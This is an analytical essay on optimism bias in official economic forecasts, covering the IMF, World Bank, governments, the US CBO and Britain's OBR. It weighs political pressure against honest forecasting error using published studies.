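Forecasts this far ahead matter most for public debt. Ho and Mauro (2015), in *Prognosis*, give the example of a government whose debt would stay at 50% of GDP if growth matched the forecast. If growth is one percentage point a year lower and the government doesn't respond, debt exceeds 70% of GDP after ten years and 120% after twenty. This assumes that each 1% shortfall in GDP adds 0.3% of GDP to the deficit.

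To judge long-run forecasts, Ho and Mauro first estimated how much a country's growth in one decade reveals about its growth in the next. From data on income per person in 142 countries between 1950 and 2010, they obtained

next decade's growth = 1.26 + 0.31 × last decade's growth

where growth is the average percentage rate per year. A country that had grown by 6% a year would be expected to grow by about 3.1% in the following decade. Past growth explained only 11% of the variation in later growth, so the equation is a poor guide to any single country. It is more useful as a benchmark for a large set of forecasts.

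They compared it with 308 projections that IMF and World Bank teams made for 70 low-income countries between 2006 and 2013, to assess whether those countries could sustain their debts. The line that best fits these projections is

forecast growth = 2.2 + 0.37 × last decade's growth

For a country whose income per person had grown at the sample average of 2.4% a year, the teams typically forecast growth of 3.1% a year for the next decade. The historical equation gives 2.0%, which is 1.1 points lower. The gap was larger for countries that had grown faster, and larger still in the twenty-year forecasts.

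Ho and Mauro attribute much of this to forecasters expecting recent success to continue. Hellwig (2018), in *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts*, likewise found that IMF growth forecasts underestimate mean reversion, the tendency of unusual growth to move back towards the average. But the two equations have similar slopes, 0.31 and 0.37, so the teams did expect most of any unusual growth to fade. The equations differ more in the rate at which growth settles, staying the same from one decade to the next. That rate is about 1.8% a year in the historical equation and 3.5% in the forecasters' version. Ho and Mauro caution against separating the two effects too precisely, since many teams made the forecasts independently, but they stress that the teams were optimistic about countries with weak past growth as well as those with strong past growth.

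The benchmark compares forecasts with an equation's predictions rather than with outcomes, so a gap between the two is not a forecast error. Low-income countries might have had good reasons to expect a better decade than history suggested. All of the ten-year periods have now ended, so anyone with the original projections could check them against the outcomes.

The other limitation is that Ho and Mauro estimated their equations on data up to 2010, which include many of the outcomes they were predicting. Up to five years ahead, where they did have outcomes to compare with, the equations' median error was never more than 0.08 points in either direction, while the IMF's reached 0.37. The advantage from hindsight may be modest, because researchers had already found in 1993 that growth persists about as weakly from one decade to the next as the equations imply.

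Ho and Mauro found a similar degree of optimism in ten-year forecasts from the OECD and Consensus Economics, which cover richer countries and use different methods from the IMF and the World Bank.

### Countries that borrow from the IMF

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined the short-term forecasts in 103 IMF programmes from 2002 to 2011, in which countries borrowed from the IMF under agreed conditions. It found significant optimism about growth only in "exceptional access" programmes, such as Greece's 2010 loan, where a country borrows more than the normal limit for its quota (its financial subscription to the IMF). In other programmes, the growth forecasts were too low or not significantly biased.

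Exceptional access programmes made up less than 15% of the total but more than 85% of the money. So the IMF's growth forecasts were not optimistic for most programmes, but they were optimistic for the group of countries that received most of the money it lent.

IMF staff often reduced or reversed the optimism in their forecasts at the first review, normally about three months into a programme. In the few cases where the evaluators could make a comparison, private forecasters were slower to change their numbers.

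Some of the optimism appears before the loan. Ho and Mauro found that forecasts for countries about to enter a programme were around half a point more optimistic than those for comparable countries. Governments usually ask for a loan because something has gone wrong, so forecasters who failed to foresee the crisis would produce this pattern even if they had no wish to make the programme look good. Poor data may also contribute. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office noted in a background paper that forecasts made during a crisis often rely on figures that statisticians later revise downwards.

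Programme forecasts are not optimistic about everything. In the exceptional access programmes, the IMF expected larger budget deficits than occurred, even though it also expected more growth. Forecasts of foreign-currency reserves, which a country needs to pay for imports and foreign debts, were too pessimistic as well, according to Eicher and Kawai (2024), in *Systemic bias of IMF reserve and debt forecasts for program countries*. They studied 287 programmes since 1992 and measured reserves by the number of months of imports they would cover. For forecasts of the current year, the fitted line was

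actual reserves = 0.75 + 0.95 × forecast reserves

When the IMF forecast that a country's reserves would cover two months of imports, they ended up covering about 2.65 months on average. This bias appeared in rich and poor borrowers, under fixed and floating exchange rates, and at high and low inflation, although it was not significant in a small group of low-income countries with fixed exchange rates. But when Eicher and Kawai measured reserves in dollars instead of months of imports, the bias disappeared in programmes from about 2010 onwards.

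They had data on short-term foreign debt for only 124 programmes. Those forecasts were also generally too low, which is optimistic for debt because it means countries ended up owing more than the IMF expected. The errors may be connected, because if the IMF sets its reserve forecasts in proportion to short-term debt, underestimating the debt would also make it underestimate reserves.

Other programme forecasts have done better. Eicher and Kawai (2022), in *IMF Trade Forecasts for Crisis Countries*, found that import forecasts were largely unbiased. Eicher, Kuenzel and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasts in times of crises*, examined 29 economic variables and found that the IMF's forecasts for countries in crisis consistently beat naive ones, though with room for improvement. An optimistic growth forecast can still contain useful information, and a simple rule might do worse.

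### The World Bank, and the quality of national statistics

*Data Transparency and GDP Growth Forecast Errors* (Gatti, Lederman and colleagues, 2023) studied the growth forecasts that the World Bank published each January from 2010 to 2020, mainly for developing countries. The Bank's forecasts for the year just beginning were too high by 1.3 percentage points on average, and the IMF's January forecasts for the same countries were too high by 1.5 points.

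The pandemic explains most of this. Without 2020, the averages fall to 0.4 points for the Bank and 0.7 for the IMF, so one year out of eleven accounted for about 70% of the Bank's total error. Nobody could reasonably have expected a forecaster in January 2020 to predict the pandemic and its effects. The Bank's remaining 0.4 points is still more optimism than Celasun and colleagues found in the IMF's current-year forecasts. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a January forecaster knows less about the year than one in April or October. The sample also has few rich countries and includes the wars and disasters that Celasun and colleagues removed.

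The Middle East and North Africa had the largest errors. The Bank's forecasts for the region were 2.5 percentage points too high on average, over a period when its economies grew about 1% a year.

Gatti and colleagues tested whether poor statistics were partly to blame. They used the Bank's Statistical Capacity Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on their statistical methods, how often they run censuses and surveys, and how regularly they publish key figures. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly 83 rather than 68, was associated with errors that were on average 0.44 points smaller in the Bank's forecasts and 0.49 points smaller in the IMF's. The Bank's forecasts missed by about 2.5 points on average, ignoring direction. Forecasts for countries with weak statistics also tended to be more optimistic.

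The link held when they allowed for income, population, armed conflict and changes in the prices of export commodities. But a country's statistical capacity changes slowly, so they couldn't fully separate it from other lasting features, such as how well the government works. Missing data would make forecasts less accurate, but it's less clear why it would make them too high. Forecasters may fill the gaps with hopeful assumptions, or early figures may make the economy look stronger than it is.

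After adjustment for differences between countries, the Bank's forecasts were 0.2 to 0.3 points less optimistic than the IMF's, and more accurate by a similar amount. Both sets of forecasts date from January, so timing is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Most of the people who made this comparison work for the Bank, so an outside check would be useful.

### When growth beats the forecasts

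Since the pandemic, short-term forecasts of world growth have more often been too low. In January 2023, the World Bank cut its growth forecast for that year by 1.3 percentage points, to 1.7% (*Global Outlook*, 2023). By June it had raised the forecast to 2.1% (Fortune, 2023).

Private forecasters were also too gloomy in 2022–24. According to the World Bank's *Economic growth in 2025 has defied the gloomy expectations*, their January forecasts of world growth were too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year in that period, whereas in 2011–19 they were too high by only about 0.1 points a year. The United States accounted for more than 60% of the 2022–24 error.

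In 2025, private forecasters cut their forecast of world growth by 0.4 points between January and May, after the United States raised tariffs sharply. By November they expected about 2.7%, roughly what they had expected in January. Their forecast for the United States went from 2.2% to 1.2% and back up to 2.0%. The November figures were still forecasts, but most of the year was over. Growth was higher than forecasters had expected in the spring, but not higher than they had expected in January, so their mistake was to overreact to the tariffs.

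Celasun and colleagues found that the IMF similarly forecast too much growth during the 2008 crisis and too little in the recovery. They suggested that its economists may have been compensating for their earlier optimism. Automatically marking down every official forecast would have made the errors worse in both recoveries.

The recent surprises don't contradict the evidence of medium-term optimism, because they concern forecasts for the year in which they were made. World growth is also a weighted average in which the largest economies count most, and the IMF's optimism has been more common in its forecasts for small countries. A forecast of world growth can therefore be accurate even when the forecasts for most countries are too optimistic.

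### What can be said at each horizon

The table compares median errors in growth forecasts, in percentage points. Celasun and colleagues averaged each country's errors and then took the median of those averages, while the other two columns give the median of all the individual errors.

| Horizon | Celasun and colleagues: IMF, 2004–17 | Ho and Mauro: IMF, 1990–2012 | Gatti and colleagues: World Bank, 2010–20 |
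|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | −0.1 | Slightly negative | +0.3 |
| Next year | About 0 | +0.07 | +0.7 |
| Two years ahead | +0.3 | +0.20 | +1.3 |
| Three to five years ahead | +0.5 | +0.31 to +0.37 | No data |

In each column, forecasts for two years ahead are more optimistic than those for the current year. The amount of optimism differs between columns, partly because the World Bank column covers mainly developing countries and includes the pandemic.

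Most users have no good reason to adjust IMF forecasts for the current year or the next, provided they remember that the IMF makes little allowance for a recession. They have more reason for caution with forecasts for low-income countries, January forecasts for developing countries, and the first forecast in a very large loan programme. In all these cases, the typical error of one or two percentage points matters more than the average bias.

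There is fairly consistent evidence that forecasts for two years ahead are too optimistic, but the size of the bias is uncertain. The evidence is stronger at three to five years, where a typical IMF growth forecast has been too high by between a third and half a percentage point a year. Subtracting that amount is a poor way to correct the forecast for a particular country, since some forecasts have been too low and others more than a point too high. A better first check is to compare the forecast with the country's long-run average growth and ask what would make the next few years better than that.

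Ten- and twenty-year growth forecasts for low-income countries look too high by about one percentage point a year or more, judged by past growth. This is the largest gap at any horizon but also the least tested, because it comes from comparing the forecasts with an equation's estimates rather than with actual growth.

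## What the record shows for governments and fiscal councils

Governments have mostly been too optimistic about their own economies and budgets, especially when forecasting further ahead. The Congressional Budget Office, which works for the US Congress rather than the president, has been less optimistic about growth than the White House. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is also independent, but it has repeatedly overestimated productivity growth.

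### Forecasts by 33 governments

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) compares official forecasts of growth and the budget balance with the outcomes in 33 countries, up to 2009. Twenty-six were European, because the European Union's budget rules make governments there report their forecasts. The others were the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Chile, Mexico and South Africa. Frankel could find no such record for most developing countries, so the results may not apply to them.

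| Horizon | Average error, budget balance (% of GDP) | Average error, growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Two years | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Three years | +1.5 | +1.8 |

A positive error on the budget balance means the deficit was larger, or the surplus smaller, than forecast. A government that forecast a deficit of 1.5% of GDP three years ahead would on average have ended up with a deficit of 3%, the most that EU rules normally allow.

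In the United States and Britain the three-year error was about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of their average deficit. In effect, both governments kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear within three years, and it never did. (The British forecasts came from the Treasury, since the OBR did not yet exist.)

Frankel gives an example of how an optimistic forecast can help the people who publish it. In 2001 the White House projected budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to approve long-term tax cuts and spending increases. The ten-year outlook soon swung to a deficit of about $5 trillion. The tax cuts and extra spending caused some of that swing, so not all of it was forecast error. But according to Frankel, part of the original optimism was a belief that tax cuts would raise growth enough to increase revenue.

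Not every government was optimistic. On average, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa had better budget outcomes than they forecast. Chile's budget forecasts showed no optimism, and its one-year growth forecasts were 0.8 percentage points too low. Frankel attributes this to Chile's practice of keeping politicians away from the forecasts.

Optimism about growth explains much of the optimism about budgets. When growth fell one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance typically fell short by about half a percent of GDP. The average growth error is enough to account for nearly all of the budget error in one-year forecasts, and for about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point error in three-year forecasts. Governments may also promise to restrain spending and then give in to pressure. Frankel suggests that some know this will happen and publish an ambitious number anyway, as a goal for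 the rest of the government.

The three-year results need the most caution. They rest on fewer than 180 forecasts, and many of the European series cover only 2001–09, a short period that ended with a crash in nearly every country at once. Even sensible forecasts would look optimistic over those years. Frankel's significance tests don't account for one crash causing errors in many countries, so they make the evidence look stronger than it is. Frankel cites research with data only up to 2004, which found that Britain had tended to overestimate its deficits.

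The crash can't be the whole explanation, because other studies in Frankel's review had already found significant optimism in France, Italy and Portugal between 1991 and 2002. Another found that Japan's official growth forecasts, made 16 months ahead, were 0.7 percentage points too high on average and less accurate than private ones.

### Booms and deficit rules

Governments were most optimistic when their economies were already doing well. Frankel measured a boom by how far output stood above a smooth long-run trend. For budget forecasts three years ahead, the fitted line was

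budget error = 1.36 + 0.29 × percentage by which output exceeds trend

The forecast balance was too high by about 1.4% of GDP when output was on trend, and by about 2.5% when output was 4% above trend. The effect on growth forecasts was larger, at 0.67 percentage points for each 1% that output exceeded trend.

A finance minister who expects a boom to last sees no reason to save any of the extra tax revenue. Frankel thinks this helps explain why the United States, Britain and most euro countries failed to build up surpluses in 2002–07, and then had little room to borrow when the recession came.

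However, booms are much easier to recognise afterwards. If Frankel fitted the trend to the whole period, as seems likely, the crash pulled it down and made the preceding years look more like a boom than they had at the time. Any forecaster who didn't foresee the crash would then show some of this pattern, even without wishful thinking.

Frankel also concluded that forecasts were too optimistic in slumps, because governments expected a quick recovery, but the evidence for this is weaker. Frankel replaced the gap between output and trend with its absolute size, which is large in both booms and slumps, and found that errors in forecasts two and three years ahead rose with it. Very large errors in booms could produce that result alone. In the full sample, the absolute size of the gap also fits the data less well than the gap itself. Estimating the average error in slumps separately would have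 been better.

The other main finding is that governments under the Stability and Growth Pact, which is meant to keep euro countries' deficits below 3% of GDP, made more optimistic budget forecasts two years ahead. They overestimated their budget balances by 0.9% of GDP more than other governments did. In forecasts made one and three years ahead, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

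Nearly all the extra optimism came in booms. In euro countries, each 1% by which output exceeded its trend added 0.51% of GDP to the error in two-year budget forecasts, compared with 0.26% in the sample as a whole. Frankel's equation doesn't estimate a separate boom effect for countries outside the pact, so it doesn't directly test whether euro countries differed from them, but the comparison with the whole sample suggests that they did.

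Frankel's explanation is that a government facing a deficit limit can cut spending, raise taxes or forecast that growth will solve the problem. The forecast upsets nobody until the outcome is known. Other researchers had called this "planning to cheat".

In the five years before joining the euro, countries made growth forecasts that were significantly too high, but their budget forecasts were not. Admission depended on the deficits they actually reported, so an optimistic budget forecast would have gained them little. This fits the idea that governments respond to incentives, although it doesn't explain their optimism about growth.

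A target can also make forecasts more pessimistic. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, after it strengthened its budget rules. According to research that Frankel cites, the government probably wanted to avoid missing its balanced-budget target. Finance ministries have reason to forecast cautiously when they face penalties for bad outcomes, and optimistically when a good forecast is enough to comply with the rule.

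### The CBO and the White House

The United States is a good place to test how independence affects forecasts, because the CBO and the White House have forecast the same economy every year for decades. The table gives the average errors in their real growth forecasts, in percentage points, from the CBO's 2023 review. The private forecast is the Blue Chip consensus, which averages the predictions of about 50 forecasters.

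| Forecast | CBO | White House | Private forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth over two years, 1980–2021 | About 0 | +0.3 | About 0 |
| Average growth over five years, 1979–2018 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

At both horizons, the White House was about 0.3 percentage points a year more optimistic than the CBO. Over five years, that adds up to a difference of about 1.5% in the level of output.

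Some of this gap arises because the White House assumes that Congress will adopt the president's budget, whereas the CBO assumes that current law continues. If the president proposes measures that would raise growth and Congress rejects them, the White House forecast will be too high even if its economists judged the economy correctly. The CBO also cites several outside studies that found no statistically significant bias in either body's short-term forecasts. So the comparison suggests that independence helps, but doesn't establish by how much.

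The White House did better on short-term interest rates. Its five-year forecasts were 0.8 percentage points too high on average, compared with 1.2 for the CBO and 1.3 for private forecasters. Forecasting lower rates makes a president's budget look more affordable, and because rates kept falling in this period, it also made the forecasts more accurate.

The CBO's interest-rate forecasts were too high, a pessimistic error because it makes future deficits look worse. But its five-year forecasts of growth in wages and salaries were 0.9 percentage points too high, which would lead it to expect too much tax revenue. Its latest budget errors have been pessimistic. Its June 2024 projection of the 2025 deficit was too large by 0.7% of GDP, or 0.3% excluding customs duties. Its average error at that horizon, ignoring direction, is 1.1%.

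In its 2017 review, the CBO acknowledged that it had tended to overestimate longer-term economic trends. The 2023 edition traces many errors in growth forecasts to changes in productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. American productivity grew by 2.8% a year in the 25 years before 1974, and then by about 1.5% a year until the mid-1990s. In the 1970s most forecasters expected the old rate to return, so their growth forecasts were too high.

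In 1997 productivity sped up, largely because of information technology, and grew by more than 3% a year for nearly a decade. This time the forecasts were too low for several years. In 2006 growth slowed again, to 1.4% a year, for reasons the CBO says economists still don't fully understand.

Recessions added to the errors because forecasters rarely predicted them and also misjudged the recoveries. Until the early 1990s, the American economy usually grew fast for several quarters after a recession. Later recoveries were much slower, so forecasters who expected the old pattern predicted too much growth.

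The CBO and the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, both tended to forecast too little growth in the 1980s and 1990s and too much from 2000 onwards. The CBO's average error at two years is near zero because these long periods of error offset each other.

### The OBR and British productivity

British productivity grew by 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and by 0.5% a year in the decade after it. It has barely grown since the pandemic, according to the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank. For most of this period, the OBR expected growth much closer to the old rate.

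The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) lowered its productivity forecasts in steps. The largest cut came in November 2017, when it reduced expected productivity growth in the final year of its forecast by 0.6 percentage points. In March 2020 it took off another 0.1 points because of continued weakness and the effects of leaving the European Union. In March 2025 it acknowledged that its successive forecasts of trend productivity had been too optimistic (OBR, 2025). Over ten years, it had reduced its assumption for medium-term growth from about 2.2% a year to 1¼%.

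That November it cut the assumption again, to 1.0%. It expected trend growth to rise from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030, as Moore reported.

Even changes this small matter a great deal to a government with strict fiscal targets. Before the November cut, the Resolution Foundation estimated that lowering productivity growth by 0.2 points a year would leave a £14 billion shortfall in the public finances in 2029–30. Closing it would take the equivalent of adding about 2p to the basic rate of income tax.

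The OBR explained its 1¼% as roughly halfway between growth before the crisis and growth after it. That makes the forecast a weighted average:

forecast = w × 2.2 + (1 − w) × 0.5

where w is the weight on the pre-crisis decade. A forecast of 2.2% puts all the weight on that decade. At 1.25% the weight is 44%, and at 1.0% it is about 30%. The OBR need not have calculated its latest forecast in this way, but the formula shows how much of the old trend it still expects to return.

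Two think tanks, IPPR and the Resolution Foundation, made reasonable arguments against another cut. IPPR pointed out that the firmer data matched the OBR's March 2025 forecast, and that the Bank of England had just raised its own estimate of potential productivity. The Resolution Foundation calculated from tax records that productivity had grown by 1.6% in the year to mid-2025, while the official figures showed a fall of 0.5%. It believed the official survey had overstated employment growth.

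The Resolution Foundation nevertheless supported a cut. One good year is weak evidence about a trend, and outside the pandemic British productivity growth had not averaged more than 1% over any five-year period since 2008. The OBR's assumption of 1¼% was also well above that of most other forecasters. Others had adjusted further by 2025, so the OBR's optimism is hard to attribute entirely to a surprise that nobody could have foreseen.

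The think tank also complained that the OBR didn't explain what would make it change its mind, and suggested an annual review of the productivity forecast, published before the budget process begins. Alongside the November cut, the OBR did publish a paper, *Forecasting productivity* (2025), on its approach and some alternative scenarios.

### Serving a sponsor and learning slowly

A forecast that serves its sponsor is biased towards what the sponsor wants people to believe. A forecaster who is slow to recognise a new trend expects too much growth after a slowdown and too little after an acceleration. When growth has slowed, either problem can lead to the same overestimate.

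Some slowness is unavoidable. Suppose a forecaster knows that trend productivity growth is either 2.2% or 0.5%, and that growth in any one year varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The trend drops to 0.5% while the forecaster is still 95% sure that it is 2.2%, so the odds against the new trend are 19 to 1. In a typical year, the new data raise the logarithm of the odds in favour of the new trend by

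(2.2 − 0.5)² ÷ (2 × 1.5²) = 0.64

which means that the odds are multiplied by about 1.9. It takes between four and five years for the two trends to look equally likely. The best forecast at that point is 1.35%, the average of the two, which is still 0.85 points too high. So an honest forecaster who uses the data perfectly can be too optimistic for years.

After ten years, however, this forecaster would be about 97% sure of the new trend and would forecast growth of about 0.55%. The OBR was still near the halfway point in March 2025, about 17 years after the financial crisis. Real forecasters have a harder job, because statisticians keep revising the data, the trend could take any value, and the effects of a financial crisis might fade. Even so, the OBR's forecasts make sense only if it had good reason to expect a recovery, and that reason weakened the longer the recovery failed to arrive.

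The American record suggests that forecasters were slow to recognize changes in productivity growth. The CBO and private forecasters were too optimistic after growth slowed in the 1970s and too pessimistic after it accelerated in 1997, which is hard to explain by a constant wish to please anyone. Frankel cites research showing that even the White House budget office erred in both directions, overestimating revenue in 1986–93 and underestimating it in 1993–99.

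In Britain, productivity growth has mostly disappointed since the OBR was founded, so the OBR's record doesn't allow the same comparison. The government benefited from high productivity forecasts, and City AM reported in 2025 that the prospect of a downgrade frustrated ministers. But this isn't evidence that anyone influenced the forecasts, and the OBR did lower its forecast.

A revenue shortfall costs a budget planner the same whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters for later forecasts. If a new technology raised productivity growth, forecasters who learn slowly would start to predict too little growth, and users in the habit of marking their forecasts down would make the error worse.

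### British borrowing in 2024–25

The OBR's June 2026 evaluation covers a much larger error, which had little to do with optimism about growth. The table compares two OBR forecasts for the financial year 2024–25 with the outcome.

| | Forecast in March 2023 | Forecast in March 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government borrowing | £85 billion | £87 billion | £152 billion |
| Real growth | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
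| Inflation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Bank of England interest rate | 3.5% | 4.4% | 4.9% |

Borrowing was £65 billion, or about 2% of GDP, higher than the OBR had forecast only a year ahead, even though growth was 0.3 percentage points higher than it had forecast at the same time. Its growth forecast from the year before was 0.6 points too high, as was its October 2024 forecast for calendar year 2025 (2.0% forecast, 1.4% actual).

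That last forecast included a boost from the government's extra spending. Some economists had argued that the OBR underestimates such boosts, but growth fell short of the forecast by about as much as the boost. The OBR couldn't tell whether it had overestimated the effect of the budget or the strength of the economy beforehand, but it concluded that it probably hadn't underestimated the boost.

Almost all of the error in the March 2024 borrowing forecast was in spending, which came out £64 billion higher than forecast. Tax and other receipts nearly matched the forecast, but only because stronger earnings and other economic changes added about £20 billion while other differences took away about the same amount.

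Spending was higher partly because inflation lasted longer than the OBR expected after the 2022 surge in energy prices. Inflation raised welfare payments and the interest on government debt. Interest rates also stayed higher than forecast. The OBR bases its interest-rate forecasts on what financial markets expect, so investors made the same mistake.

The other main reason was a change in policy. In autumn 2024 a new government raised departmental spending well above the plans the OBR had used in its forecasts. The OBR has to take stated plans as given, so this part of the error is not a failure of its economic judgement. The two causes overlap, though, because inflation had reduced what departments could buy with their budgets, which made an increase more likely.

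Ministers can also reduce the forecast deficit just by promising to hold down spending in later years. One year's error can't show how often this happens, but anyone who relies on an OBR borrowing forecast should check whether both the spending plans and the growth forecast are believable.

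## How to tell political pressure from honest error

Researchers can't tell from the size of a forecast error whether a minister asked for a high number or an economist misread the data. They therefore look at which countries get the most optimistic forecasts, when those countries get them, and whether forecasters with nothing at stake make the same mistake.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
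|---|---|
| Someone bends the forecast to meet a budget rule or justify a loan | Optimism where the number unlocks a decision, and less of it among outside forecasters |
| Forecasters defer to powerful member states | Better forecasts for those states and their allies, especially before elections |
| Forecasters assume that planned reforms will happen and work | Optimism that grows with the size of the plan, with or without a loan |
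| Forecasters misread booms | Too much growth forecast after a credit boom, by everyone |
| Forecasters overreact to news | Forecasts too high after an upward revision and too low after a downward one |
| Forecasters fit a story too closely to recent data | High forecasts too high and low ones too low, especially far ahead |
| Some forecasters are optimists | The same person errs in the same direction about different countries |

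Only the first two rows involve political or institutional pressure. Several explanations can be true at once, and some are hard to separate. For example, a government that borrows from the IMF usually promises large budget cuts. An optimistic forecast could then come from a wish to justify the loan or from underestimating how much the cuts will hurt growth.

### Loans and budget cuts

One way to separate those two causes is to look at countries that plan large cuts without borrowing. *Optimism Bias in Growth Forecasts* (Ismail, Perrelli and Yang, 2020) does this with IMF growth forecasts from 2003 to 2017. It compares forecasts for 55 loan programmes with the IMF's routine forecasts, and counts subsidised loans to poor countries as routine cases.

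They measured planned cuts by the forecast change in the primary balance, the budget balance before interest payments. They called a planned tightening "large" if it was more than half a standard deviation above the country's past average. Their estimates imply that each 1% of GDP of tightening planned for a year went with the following extra optimism, in percentage points, about that year's growth.

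| Planned tightening | Routine forecasts | Programme forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 0 | +0.14 |
| Large | +0.11 | +0.26 |

If a government planned to tighten by 3% of GDP in one year, the IMF's growth forecast for that year would be about 0.3 points more optimistic without a loan and 0.8 points more optimistic with one. So lending doesn't explain all of the optimism about austerity. The extra optimism with a loan might come from political pressure, but the evidence that this extra optimism exists is weak. It was significant only at the 10% level in the main estimate, and it disappeared when Ismail and colleagues analysed the forecasts from 2009–16 separately.

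They suspect that IMF economists underestimate the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which output falls for each unit of spending cuts or tax rises. To test this, they used planned tightening to predict actual tightening, and found that growth forecasts were more optimistic where the predicted tightening was larger. The test assumes that planned tightening is related to errors in growth forecasts only through the tightening that governments actually carry out. But in a footnote, they suggest that an optimistic forecast can also make a harsh programme look workable and help it win approval. That would produce the same correlation even if the economists knew the multiplier perfectly.

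Their method compares different years within one forecast, so it also can't detect a forecast that someone has raised by the same amount in every year. Simple averages are more useful for that. On average, programme forecasts were slightly less optimistic than routine ones, which counts against a general habit of inflating them. But the crisis has usually struck by the time a country asks for a loan, so programme forecasters have the advantage of not having to predict it. Pressure could also be confined to the largest loans, where the IMF's own evaluators found the most optimism.

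Ismail and colleagues found no link between optimism and the number of structural reforms a borrower had promised. This is only weak evidence that the IMF judges reforms well, because a count gives a minor change in accounting rules the same weight as the privatisation of a national airline.

Budget rules provide better evidence of political pressure. Frankel found that euro governments' two-year budget forecasts were unusually optimistic under the deficit limit, but not in the years before those governments joined the euro. Underestimating the fiscal multiplier wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

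### Credit booms

Frankel also found that governments were most optimistic during booms, but he may have identified the booms with hindsight. Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf (2021), in *Macrofinancial Causes of Optimism in Growth Forecasts*, used only information available to forecasters at the time. For 218 IMF programmes approved between 2000 and 2019, they calculated how far lending to the private sector, as a share of GDP, exceeded its average for the previous five years. They then measured how much this gap had widened in the two years before the loan.

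When the gap had widened by one standard deviation (8.1 percentage points), the IMF's forecast of growth over the next two years was about 0.6 points a year more optimistic, which adds up to overestimating output by about 1.2% after two years.

Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf found this pattern not only in programme forecasts but also in the IMF's routine forecasts and in those of private forecasters, who have no loan to justify. This suggests that the wish to justify loans is not the cause, since it should affect only programme forecasts. Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf think forecasters underestimate how quickly credit falls back after a boom. They also considered whether the IMF underestimated the effect of the tighter policies it required, or whether governments failed to carry them out, but judged both explanations unlikely.

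The effect was smaller outside programmes, so political pressure may have added to an honest mistake. Private forecasters also read the IMF's numbers, so they may have copied some of its optimism.

Bad luck also explains a good deal of the error. The 32 programmes approved in 2008 and 2019 had a median error of nearly 3.1 points a year, because a global crisis hit soon afterwards. In all other years, the median error for loans on ordinary terms was only 0.07 points. If the institution had routinely inflated its forecasts to justify lending, the typical error would have been larger.

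### Friends of the United States

The United States holds about 17% of the votes at the IMF, enough to block major decisions. In *The political economy of IMF forecasts* (2008), Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland tested whether US allies received more favorable forecasts. They examined autumn forecasts of the next year's growth and inflation for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005, and measured alliance by how often a country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly.

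The clearest result was for inflation before elections, when a low forecast makes the government look good. As an election approached, countries that usually voted against the United States received inflation forecasts that were too high, while those that voted with it received lower ones. Kenya, for example, voted with the United States 21% of the time in 2002, an election year. The IMF had forecast inflation of 5% for Kenya that year, but it was 2%.

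Dreher and colleagues also found signs of what they call "defensive forecasting", in which the IMF protects its reputation as a lender by issuing overly optimistic forecasts for countries that owe it money. Countries with a larger share of the IMF's outstanding loans received lower inflation forecasts, but this result appeared in only one of the study's two main statistical methods.

The results for growth are much less stable. In one method, a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of votes cast with the United States was associated with a growth forecast about 0.7 points more optimistic. In the other, the difference was more than 6 points, which is hard to believe. When they removed countries with a high risk of default, the second method gave a large effect in the opposite direction. They found no link between growth forecasts and elections in the full sample. They also found no effect on growth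 or inflation forecasts from a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, which earlier research had linked to easier loans.

Some of the inflation errors were also enormous. The IMF's forecast for Argentina in 2003 was 35 points too high, and its forecast for Romania in 2000 was 29 points too low. A few countries in turmoil may therefore account for much of the apparent favouritism.

Even a stable correlation wouldn't establish intent. The IMF also forecast lower inflation for countries with fixed exchange rates, perhaps to avoid frightening investors, but Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that staff may instead trust fixed exchange rates too much. People inside the IMF had told them that staff do adjust forecasts after running the models. They concluded that someone would need inside knowledge to find out why staff adjusted any particular forecast.

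### Overreaction and overfitting

Forecasters can also produce optimism by misjudging how much a piece of news matters. A common test compares each forecast error with the latest revision:

forecast error = a + b × revision + residual

If forecasters use news well, b is zero. Suppose they raise a growth forecast from 2% to 3%, and growth is typically 2.7% after such a revision. They moved the forecast by 1 point, which was 0.3 points too far, so b is 0.3. A negative b would mean they hadn't moved it far enough.

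Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, applied this test to IMF forecasts published between 1990 and 2024, covering 13 economic variables and up to 188 countries. The IMF overreacted to news in general, and more strongly to good news than to bad. If upward revisions go too far and downward ones are about right, the errors don't cancel, which could make forecasts too optimistic on average without anyone wanting them to be.

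The overreaction was weaker in downturns and in countries with IMF programmes. Aktuğ and Rezghi suggest that economists pay more attention when a mistake would do more harm, including to their own reputations. If loans mainly created pressure for hopeful forecasts, economists might be expected to react more strongly to good news in programme countries. However, this test would miss steady pressure, because a forecast that is always a point too high can still be revised correctly when news arrives.

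Hellwig's explanation is overfitting, or treating accidental details of past experience as general rules. Forty years of data on 190 countries contain only 1,520 separate five-year periods, and many of those had the same global shocks. An economist who knows a country well can always find a story that fits its recent past, but that story may be useless for predicting its future.

Hellwig illustrates this with artificial data in which 49 variables affect the outcome. With a small sample, a model that used all 49 predicted worse than one that used none, because it fitted chance patterns in the sample too closely.

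The IMF's longer forecasts follow much the same pattern. Hellwig found that five-year-ahead growth forecasts for low-income countries would have been more accurate if the IMF had moved each one almost halfway towards the group's average. Hellwig found no such systematic problem in forecasts of annual growth in advanced economies.

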